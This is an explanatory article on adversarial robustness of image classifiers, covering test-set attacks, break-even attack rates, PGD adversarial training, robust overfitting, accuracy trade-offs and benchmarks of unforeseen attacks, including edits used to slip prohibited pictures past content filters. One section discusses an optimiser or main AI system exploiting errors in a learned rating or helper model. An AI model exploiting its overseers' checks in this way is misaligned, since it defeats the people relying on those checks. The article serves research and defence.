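Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the attack with "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The app was reasonably accurate on ordinary pictures, but in Twitter posts the researchers found that users had fooled it with everyday objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, and with a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users knew nothing about the app's training data or architecture, and presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning. The posts don't show how many attempts it took, since people are more likely to share a funny mistake than a correct answer. Still, they show that anyone with a phone and some patience can find errors.

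The test set attack does not help someone who must get one particular photograph past the model. But it supports the case for natural robustness, because a model that makes fewer errors on ordinary and naturally shifted inputs is also harder to attack this way. Gilmer and colleagues recommend a related security test, which measures accuracy under several kinds of random alteration that the developers left out of training. A model that fails under crude random changes will also fail against a skilled attacker who is allowed to make the same changes.

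### Goodfellow's dissent

A model that rarely errs on random inputs can still be easy to attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe a model, trained on artificial data, that erred on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs, yet an attacker who searched deliberately could find errors reliably.

Ian Goodfellow's co-authors reason that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow disagrees, arguing that the volume is irrelevant in most cases. For any starting picture, the one-step gradient attack produces a single point among all the permitted changes. A single point has no volume, so random changes would essentially never land on it, but an attacker can compute it directly.

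Repeatable errors, and errors that different filters share, matter too. If a spammer finds by luck that one odd picture gets past a spam filter, the defender can block that picture, and the spammer has to start again. But a method that can alter almost any picture to get past the filter keeps working after the defender has blocked the first hundred results. If the method also works on other companies' filters, the spammer can develop it on a filter they own.

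The two views are compatible once we specify how the attacker searches. An attacker who submits random inputs to a model with error rate e needs about 1/e attempts to find an error. One with access to the model's gradients may need only one attempt, however small e is. The evidence on phishing and malware suggests that most attackers use neither method and instead rely on human judgement about which crude alterations might work. Neither clean accuracy nor norm-bounded robust accuracy measures how well a model withstands such alterations.

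### The break-even share of attacks

Goodfellow's advice to consider how often an attacker will be present leads to a simple calculation. Suppose that model A withstands none of the attacks in some threat model, while model B withstands 55% of them. If attackers supply a share p of all inputs, the overall accuracy of each model, in per cent, is

model A: 95(1 − p)

model B: 87(1 − p) + 55p

Model B loses 8 points on each ordinary input and gains 55 on each attacked one. It is therefore more accurate overall when 55p > 8(1 − p), which gives

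p > 8 / (8 + 55) ≈ 12.7%

For any two models, the break-even share is the clean accuracy lost divided by the sum of the clean accuracy lost and the attacked accuracy gained.

The 7.1% figure that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce is a break-even share of this kind. It comes from a comparison of three models under a ten-step attack with a maximum-norm limit. One of the three was never the best choice, although it had higher clean accuracy than the most robust model and withstood more attacks than the undefended one.

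A third model, C, shows how this can happen. Suppose it has 88% clean accuracy and withstands 30% of attacks. It beats model A only when p is above 7/37, or 18.9%, and beats model B only when p is below 1/26, or 3.8%. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so a developer should never choose model C, even though it looks like a sensible compromise.

A break-even share is only as reliable as the accuracy figures used to calculate it. If a stronger attack reduced model B's attacked accuracy from 55% to 20%, the threshold would rise from 12.7% to 28.6%. The calculation also treats p as fixed, but attackers respond to the model they face. If they can no longer benefit from small changes against model B, they may switch to large ones that defeat both models. The defence would then lose much of its benefit, and model B's clean accuracy would still be lower.

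### When errors differ in cost

If an attacked error costs r times as much as an ordinary one, as in the earlier calculation, the threshold becomes

p > 8 / (8 + 55r)

| Cost of an attacked error relative to an ordinary one (r) | Share of attacks above which model B is better |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.3% |
| 1 | 12.7% |
| 10 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.15% |

Low values of r are quite possible. Gilmer and colleagues note that marking an important email as spam is worse than letting a spam message through. A spammer who evades the filter causes the less harmful error, so a defence that loses important emails could do more harm than the spam it stops. Banks are probably in the opposite position, as the earlier example of loan fraud showed. For them, an attack rate well below 1% could justify a defence that few other companies should adopt.

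A company can estimate p by auditing its own system. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions against careful human labels, which puts a probable upper limit on the share of attacks. If an audit of 1,000 inputs finds no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%. That is low enough to reject model B when r = 10, but rejecting it when r = 100 would require a clean audit of about 2,000 inputs. The audit covers only the period when it was done, so its estimate could be useless if an attack campaign starts the following week.

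The same method can compare a defence with work on natural change, which is the comparison that the argument's conclusion depends on. Suppose that 20% of all inputs have shifted naturally, and that a developer could raise model A's accuracy on them by 10 points without affecting anything else. This would improve overall accuracy by 2 points. Replacing model A with model B would bring the same benefit only if

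55rp − 8(1 − p) = 2

This gives p = 15.9% when r = 1 and p = 1.8% when r = 10. The numbers are invented, but they show that someone who accepts the conclusion has to assume that attacks are rare enough, or do little enough harm, for the gain on natural change to be larger. That assumption is plausible for an app that identifies garden plants, but much less so for one that checks identity documents.

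### A research problem or a real threat

Small changes to an input may reveal that a model lacks a property its users take for granted, even if nobody will ever use such changes in an attack. Someone who relies on an image classifier probably assumes that it recognises objects by features a person could see. That assumption is false if an invisible change makes the classifier label a cat as guacamole, as in an example from Carlini's talk. Carlini says of the example that "this is not a real threat", since nobody has any reason to carry out such an attack, but believes that it points to something fundamental about how machine-learning models behave.

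An experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggests what the missing property might be. They altered pictures so that a model misclassified them, then trained a new model on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. To a person, the training set would have looked like birds labelled as bicycles and bicycles as birds. Yet the new model did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the label. An accurate classifier may be using such patterns all the time, even when no attacker is involved.

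This suggests that small changes matter for understanding models even where they don't matter for security. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept both purposes as valid. They recommend that researchers state in each paper whether they are studying a real vulnerability or aiming at scientific understanding, and that readers judge the paper accordingly. A study of a real vulnerability can be useful even if the problem is hard to define, provided the harm is clear. For scientific studies, researchers should choose a problem defined precisely enough to measure progress, and the paper gives the norm-bounded threat model as an example.

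Carlini (2021) makes a similar distinction in a set of slides, caring less about whether a defence is robust than about whether the field learns something new from it. Carlini also suggests that work on real systems could serve both purposes. Content filters and malware detectors, for instance, allow an attacker few queries and preprocess inputs in ways the attacker doesn't know, conditions that researchers had not studied much.

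One good reply to the objection is that evidence of a flaw is a reason to investigate it, but not necessarily a reason to deploy a defence with substantial drawbacks. A hospital that learns its classifier relies on invisible patterns should want to know whether those patterns will still appear in images from a new scanner. It could find out by testing the classifier with the new scanner, but not by measuring norm-bounded robust accuracy.

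The second reply is that a defence may hide the flaw without repairing it. As Gilmer and colleagues observed, the best norm-bounded defences essentially optimise the test score, so a high score is weak evidence that the model now relies on the features people see. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer responded to the Ilyas experiment by calling on researchers to broaden their definition of "robustness". In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues fully agree that a broader notion will become increasingly important.

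The objection is therefore a good answer to anyone who would abandon research on small changes, but it is weak advice for a company choosing a model. The research has also taken longer than its early supporters hoped. In 2017 OpenAI recommended adversarial examples as a concrete AI safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term. Eight years later, Rando and colleagues still described robustness to small changes as largely unsolved.

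### Optimisation against a learned objective

Besides attackers and natural change, another possible cause of error is an AI system that searches for inputs a model scores highly. The system may find the model's errors even though nobody wants it to. Suppose a company trains a model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and a second program writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. The second program is optimising against a learned objective, the predicted rating.

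Suppose the rating model is right about 99.99% of candidate answers but overrates the remaining 0.01% so much that any of them would beat every correctly rated answer. With 100 independent candidates, the chance that the winner is one of these errors is about 1%. With 10,000 it is 63%, and with 100,000 almost 100%. The rating model is the same in each case, and it would appear very accurate in a test on random answers. As with an attack, the inputs that matter depend on the model, because a different rating model would have led the search to different answers.

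Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* applies the idea to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Most alignment schemes rely on helper models to train or check a more capable main system. If the main system has an incentive to exploit a helper's errors, the helper has to withstand something very like an attack, so accuracy on ordinary inputs is not enough.

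Another reason to test such systems with human attackers, according to Carlini, is that an attacker provides an estimate of the worst case. If a determined attacker cannot make a model do something, the model is unlikely to do it by chance. This reasoning is sound as long as the attacker searched thoroughly and could have used the inputs that might occur by chance. An attacker's success, however, does not imply that the same failure will ever occur by chance. The argument also lends little support to norm-bounded tests, because an attacker who fails within a small distance of existing pictures has learned nothing about inputs further away.

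The main weakness in using this objection to defend work on small changes is that a program that writes answers has no starting input to stay close to, and may produce something unlike anything in the training data. It is closer to the unconstrained attacker described earlier than to the norm-bounded one. A defence that works only near known inputs could fix none of the errors in the example.

The analogy with an attacker is also imperfect. An attacker looks for errors, whereas an optimiser looks for high scores, and many high-scoring answers are good. How often the search selects an error depends on how the highest-scoring errors compare with the highest-scoring good answers. In the example, errors always win because they are assumed to score higher than the best good answers. If the best good answers scored just as highly, a longer search would find more of them too, and the share of errors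 among the selected answers would not necessarily grow.

Developers can also change the task so that the model needs less robustness. Carlini advises alignment researchers to avoid any problem that would require them to solve adversarial examples first, since the field has made so little progress on them. In the example, the company could limit the search to 100 candidates, or have people check the winning answers and retrain the rating model on its mistakes. But a shorter search finds fewer excellent answers, and human checking helps only where people can recognise a bad answer.

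## How the threat model enters adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on the worst permitted changes to its training inputs. The developer has to decide in advance which changes to permit, and this decision affects which features the trained model relies on.

### The objective and one training step

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L for the loss and S for the set of permitted changes. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that achieve

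min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(f_θ; x + δ, y)]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's task, and the outer minimisation is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training programs approximate it with a method called projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10: a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 and ten moves of 2/255 each. One training step then works as follows:

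1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and give each one a random starting change δ inside S.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered picture, and move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into S, by returning any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original to exactly 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program has made ten moves.
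5. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered pictures with respect to θ, and update θ to reduce that loss.

A pixel value that is 7/255 above the original would move to 9/255 above it, and the projection would bring it back to 8/255. Ten steps of 2/255 cover 20/255, and the permitted range is only 16/255 wide, so every value can reach either end from any starting point. After the model is updated, the program discards the altered images. It searches again the next time it processes the same originals, because the model has changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

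Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-move search makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A shorter search may be enough for most of the training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) first trained an ImageNet model on shrunken pictures with one move per picture, then briefly on full-size pictures with three moves. Using three smaller moves in the first stage as well left robust accuracy at 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 73.0% to 71.8%.

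The threat model appears in this procedure only as the set S. The rest of the formula always assumes an attacker who starts from a given picture, knows all the parameters, is satisfied with any error and moves after the developer. It has no term for the resources an attack requires or for who would gain from it. A developer who expects phishers to blur logos can use adversarial training against them only by describing blur as a set of changes that a program can search.

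The set also affects how the search moves. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) writes step 2 in a form that covers the usual norms. Under a maximum-norm limit, every colour value moves by the same amount. Under a Euclidean limit, each value moves in proportion to its slope. If the limit applies to the sum of all the changes, only the value with the steepest slope moves.

### What the permitted set does to a linear classifier

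For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier multiply each input by a weight, add up the results to get a score w·x, and predict the sign of that score. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction is correct. A change δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin, and the attacker wants this to be as negative as possible. If the norm of δ may not exceed ε, the largest possible loss of margin is

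ε × (dual norm of w)

The dual norm depends on the norm that limits the attacker. It is the sum of the absolute weights for a limit on the largest change to any coordinate, the Euclidean length of the weights for a Euclidean limit, and the largest absolute weight for a limit on the sum of the absolute changes. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses the first case, where a linear classifier withstands every permitted change to an input exactly when its margin is greater than ε times the sum of its absolute weights.

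Suppose that a classifier has one weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.1, and that ε = 0.1.

| What the limit of 0.1 applies to | Worst change | Dual norm of the weights | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest change | Every input moves by 0.1 | 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 | 1.1 |
| The Euclidean length | The first input moves by 0.071, the others by 0.0071 each | √(1 + 100 × 0.01) ≈ 1.41 | 0.14 |
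| The sum of the changes | Only the first input moves, by 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

To see which features each limit discourages, suppose that the first input is a strong feature with a value of 1, and the other hundred are weak features with a value of 0.1 each, all pointing to the correct label. The strong feature adds 1 to the margin, and the weak ones together add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The table gives the share of the margin that the attacker can remove if a developer keeps both kinds of feature, only the strong one, or only the weak ones.

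| Limit on | Both kinds | Strong feature only | Weak features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest change | 55% | 10% | 100% |
| The Euclidean length | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| The sum of the changes | 5% | 10% | 1% |

Under the maximum-norm limit, the attacker can cancel all the weak features at once, so the classifier does best to rely on the strong feature alone. Under the limit on the sum, the attacker can cancel only one weak feature, so the classifier does best to spread its reliance over the weak features. Under the Euclidean limit, it should use both kinds. The data are the same in all three rows, so a developer who adopts the maximum norm because other papers use it is also choosing which features the classifier should rely on.

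Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore the same as ordinary training with ε times the dual norm subtracted from every margin. Deep networks have no such simple formula, but *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) builds on an earlier proof that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the boundary between the classes. The penalty is larger when more of the data lie close to the boundary, and S determines what counts as close.

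### Why robust accuracy can need more data

A model can see enough examples to do well on clean test data but far too few to be robust, even when the training and test data come from the same distribution. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in d dimensions, one centred at c and the other at −c. The coordinates of c are about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of d^(1/4), up to a constant factor. For a small colour picture with d = 3,072, d^(1/4) is about 7.

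One labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner uses the example as the list of weights, reversing the signs if it came from the second class. Each weight is mostly noise, but that noise is independent of the noise in a new input. When the classifier multiplies each weight by the matching input value and adds up the thousands of products, the noise largely cancels and the signal accumulates. With high probability, the error on new inputs is at most 1%.

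An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling. Under a maximum-norm limit, the loss of margin is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes most of the weights larger in absolute value whichever way it points. Averaging n examples reduces the noise by a factor of √n. In rough terms, the signal then contributes d to the margin and the attacker can remove ε × d × d^(1/4) / √n, so the classifier is robust only if

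n > ε² × √d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough, up to a constant factor, as long as ε is at most 1/4. They also proved that if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, any learning method has an expected robust error close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. At a fixed ε, increasing the size of the pictures from 3,072 numbers to 150,528 raises √d from 55 to 388. The larger pictures therefore need about seven times as many examples for robust accuracy, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

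The attack in the proof applies the same change to every input in a class. It computes that change from the training examples, without access to the model, and the change defeats any classifier the learner produces from those examples. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the result therefore also covers a worst-case distribution shift in which no adversary adapts the inputs. Too little training data can thus leave a model vulnerable to a natural shift as well as to an attacker, although the natural shift would have to be in just the wrong direction.

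The gap depends on the data. In their second example, every input value is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, and needs only one training example to be robust. Linear classifiers, which cannot round, still need many more. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values vary continuously, the layer made no significant difference.

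### Robust overfitting

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Deep networks overfit surprisingly little in ordinary training, so developers tend to train them for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found more overfitting in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust test error was lowest soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. After that, robust error kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images. The same happened on other datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes instead of ten).

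| Data | Maximum-norm limit | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, in which the developer keeps the version of the model that did best under attack on held-out data. Its success cast doubt on several years of reported progress. TRADES, a training method that had seemed a substantial improvement, had a published robust error of 43.4%, but Rice and colleagues reached 43.2% with the older method and early stopping. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%, so the published figure had also depended on stopping early. The lowest errors in the table are slightly optimistic because they come from model versions chosen for their performance on the test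 images.

Penalising large weights, masking parts of pictures and blending pictures together all reduced the problem, but none beat early stopping. Changing the size of the network did not remove the problem. Only training with additional unlabelled data produced some versions of the model that did better than early stopping, although the results fluctuated a lot during training.

Robust overfitting may not be inevitable. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that some large networks fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still have low robust error on new data, if the classes are well separated and the permitted changes are small enough. The proof constructs these networks by hand, so it leaves open whether ordinary training would find them. In practice, researchers have relied on more data. Bartoldson and colleagues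 trained their best model on 300 million images from an image generator, about 6,000 times the number of real training images in CIFAR-10.

### The same limit on different pictures

The robust accuracy that training can reach also depends on how the images look, even when the task stays the same. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) increased the saturation of CIFAR-10 images, which pushed every colour value towards 0 or 1. They then trained and tested new models on the altered images, so there was no distribution shift between training and testing.

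At a saturation level of 16, people can still easily recognise the objects, and ordinarily trained models were almost as accurate as on the original pictures. The clean accuracy of adversarially trained models fell further, from 85.4% to 80.0%, but their robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%. Reducing the contrast instead lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%.

Part of the reason is probably that the attacker's limit stayed the same while the pictures changed. Under Ding and colleagues' formula, a saturation level of 16 turns a colour value of 0.6 into about 0.91 and a value of 0.4 into about 0.09. The difference grows from 0.2 to 0.82, but the attacker may still move each value by only 8/255, or about 0.03. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they also made versions of MNIST with equal average distances between the classes and still found different levels of robustness.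 They ruled out the idea that saturated pictures are safer because values near 0 or 1 have less room to move.

Changing the data can make a task harder for an ordinary model but easier for a robust one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, ordinary training gave 92.7% clean accuracy, and adversarial training gave 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to outlines, which removes information, clean accuracy from ordinary training fell to 88.3%, but robust accuracy from adversarial training rose to 86.6%.

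Changing the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera setting could, also shifted robust accuracy, while clean accuracy hardly changed. A company therefore cannot assume that a training method with a good benchmark score will do as well on its own images, even if it retrains the model on them. It has to measure robust accuracy again and check whether the benchmark's ε still makes sense for those images.

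### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on defences rarely report how accurate the model would be without the defence. Bunzel made this comparison for the 186 defended models on RobustBench. The last column below covers only the 90 models for which the accuracy of an undefended model with exactly the same architecture is known.

| Data and limit | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean accuracy lost, in points |
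|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary model is used for comparison. Against the most accurate ordinary model of any design, the average loss is 12.0 points on the first row and 17.9 on ImageNet. These figures are relevant to a company that could deploy any model, but they combine the effect of adversarial training with that of using an older design. The figures for matching architectures come closer to isolating adversarial training, but they may understate the loss it causes. About a quarter of the defended CIFAR-10 models had extra training data, and the ordinary ImageNet models in the comparison often came from an older training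 recipe.

Training the same network both normally and adversarially avoids some of these problems. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this for three sizes of one ImageNet model. The normally trained models reached between 80.4% and 82.7% clean accuracy, and adversarial training lowered that by about 10 points.

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. As Wang, Mo and colleagues explain, many training methods minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack:

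clean loss + β × (attacked loss − clean loss)

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, β = 1 gives standard adversarial training, and β = 1/2 gives both losses equal weight. Their own method trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, and repeatedly averages their parameters. Another approach keeps two separate classifiers and combines their outputs. According to Bunzel, a combination of this kind has the highest clean accuracy, 95.2%, of any defended CIFAR-10 model under the maximum-norm limit.

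### Whether the cost is inherent

For some distributions, no amount of data or computing power can prevent the loss of clean accuracy. Zhao describes a case with many features, each only weakly related to the label. Suppose 10,000 features have an average value of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Each feature alone predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time, but their average does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may move each feature by 0.06 can make either class look exactly like the other. If the data also contain one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and that the attacker cannot reverse, a robust classifier must rely on it and accept about 5 points less clean accuracy.

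According to Bunzel, Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is inherent rather than a product of poor training. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites work from 2020 that calculated the trade-off precisely for linear models, including a limit on what any algorithm can achieve. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training reduces the clean accuracy of one simplified language-model architecture by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data, except in a special case.

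Preetum Nakkiran has proposed a different explanation, which *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* summarises. On this view, a robust classifier has to be more complex than an accurate one, and clean accuracy falls because the available models are too simple. The rounding example from Schmidt and colleagues fits this account, since linear classifiers failed on data that a slightly more complex classifier handled well. An experiment by Ding and colleagues also fits. They rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white and trained a model with 97.65% clean accuracy and a mathematical guarantee of at most 3% robust error, which leaves almost no trade-off.

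The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the answer depends on S and the data. If every two inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart, some classifier is perfect on both clean and attacked inputs, and any loss of accuracy must come from limited data, models or training methods. If the attacker can reverse evidence that the best clean classifier needs, as with the 10,000 weak features, some loss is unavoidable. The proofs cover only particular artificial distributions, so they do not establish which case applies to photographs at the usual perturbation limits.

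Benchmark trends suggest that much of the measured loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of defended ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The largest model of Wang, Li and colleagues reached 83.9%, slightly above the 82.6% of the median ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison, though the best ordinary model reached 91.0%. The Wang and Li model had also trained on more than a billion additional pictures, which would probably have made an ordinary model more accurate too.

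### Current results and the ceiling at 8/255

In 2018, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was about 47%, according to Schmidt and colleagues. It was 66.56% when Croce and colleagues described the leaderboard in 2021. When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, the highest score under AutoAttack was 75.28%, for a 2024 model by Amini and colleagues with 93.6% clean accuracy. The further attack mentioned earlier reduced that model's robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% clean accuracy. Bunzel found no entry more recent than 2024.

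On ImageNet, the leading RobustBench entry in that survey has 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy at 4/255. The model of Wang, Li and colleagues, which the survey did not include, reached 71.0% robust accuracy under the same attacks. The ImageNet attacker can change each colour value by only half as much as the CIFAR-10 attacker, which helps explain why the scores are similar even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes.

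Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could rise with larger models and more data. They trained networks of eight sizes on artificial datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take 25,000 of that year's best chips about 3,000 years, so they concluded that further progress would require better algorithms and architectures.

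They then asked why the curve levels off below 100%. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the team's best model had misclassified. Assuming that people would have recognised every picture the model classified correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else.

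The three viewers were a small sample and, as members of the research team, not very independent. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny, and the viewers misclassified some of the 2,629 even before the attack. But the result suggests that changes within the standard 8/255 can alter the true label of CIFAR-10 pictures, which extends what Tramèr and colleagues found on handwritten digits. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and average human accuracy 96.46%.

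Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the attacks used during training also produce invalid pictures. If so, step 5 of the training procedure would teach the model to answer "horse" for a picture in which people no longer see a horse, because the change is within the set S and the formula keeps the original label.

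## Robustness to attacks not seen in training

Adversarial training prepares a model for the changes in the set S but does not guarantee robustness to changes outside it. Researchers call an attack unforeseen if the developer did not train the model against attacks of that kind or strength, even if the developer knows the attack well.

### A larger limit

The simplest mismatch occurs when an attacker makes the kind of change expected in training, but a larger one. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained copies of one network on CIFAR-10 with five maximum-norm limits and attacked every copy at every limit.

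| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Attacked at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Protection fades gradually beyond the training limit, but underestimating the attacker's limit loses more accuracy than overestimating it. Every change within 1/255 is also within 8/255, so a model that withstands attacks at the larger limit also withstands those at the smaller one. Against an attacker limited to 1/255, a model trained for 8/255 is 6.5 points less accurate than one trained for 1/255. Training for 1/255 and facing an attacker limited to 8/255 loses 22.6 points compared with training for 8/255.

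Hou and Liu propose a single network that takes ε as an extra input and rescales its internal features to match. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as the best of the five copies at each limit. The results were less consistent on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where a large version withstood 21.8% of attacks at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a model trained only for that limit. The defender also has to supply ε, which an attacker has no reason to reveal.

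### Warping, weather and other norms

It is harder to prepare a model for a new kind of change than for a larger change of the same kind. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models on a hundred ImageNet classes and tested them against eight attacks. Three attacks limited the change by a norm (its largest value, its Euclidean length or the sum of its absolute values). The others warped the picture, altered its compressed JPEG form, or covered parts of it with fog, snow or a striped texture. All eight searched for the most harmful version of the change. In one example, light snow optimised by the attack fooled a model more effectively than heavy random snow.

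Some attacks are much harder to withstand than others, so Kang and colleagues compared each model with models trained against the attack being tested. They added up the model's accuracy at six strengths of the attack, divided by the total of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack had achieved at those strengths, and multiplied by 100. A model that scores 100 does as well overall as the models trained against the attack. The unforeseen score in the table averages the scores for the six attacks other than the maximum-norm and Euclidean ones.

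| Training | Clean accuracy | Maximum-norm score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Maximum norm, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Maximum norm, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Maximum norm, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean norm, 2,400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training gives some protection outside S, since every defended model beat the ordinary one. But raising the maximum-norm limit from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the score on the attack used in training and lowered the score on unforeseen attacks, a decline that a team measuring only norm-bounded robustness would have missed.

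Testing at only one attack strength can also be misleading. A model trained under a Euclidean limit seemed to resist slight warping but lost that protection when the warping was stronger.

Training without any attacks also helped, though much less than adversarial training. AugMix, which mixes random simple edits of each training picture, raised a standard network's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%.

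### The worst of 180 attacks

An average over attacks can hide a complete failure against one of them. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including norm-bounded changes, warping and recolouring. They also divided each model's performance on each attack by that of the best model known for that attack, and reported the average and lowest ratios. A model that equalled the best on 179 of the 180 attacks and failed completely on the last would have an average ratio of 99.4% and a lowest ratio of 0%.

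The 16 defences did reasonably well on average, but in the worst case all of them did worse than random guessing. An attacker can make a classifier wrong nearly every time by altering the image, but can't affect random guesses, which don't depend on the image.

The average score matters for an attacker who picks a method without knowing how the model will respond, and the minimum matters for one who can try every method. The minimum depends on how strong the benchmark's attacks are, since adding a harder one can only lower it. The minimum is therefore good evidence that none of these models is secure against a flexible attacker, but a poor estimate of how often a real attack would succeed.

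Dai and colleagues distinguish between developers who know all, some, or none of the attacks they will face. They consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classifiers, since attackers can use published methods as well as new ones.

### Edits that get past content filters

In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) simulated attempts to post prohibited pictures, using 22 edits similar to those they had seen attackers use against Google's image filters. The edits include overlaying icons, adding halftone dots and pasting the picture into another scene at an angle. The researchers tuned each edit to be as damaging as possible to one large model, while checking that people could still recognise at least 48 of 50 sample pictures.

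Developers may train on 19 of the edits. The other three are held out, and a model gets credit for a picture only if it classifies all three altered versions correctly. The task is fairly easy, with 16 broad classes such as "dog".

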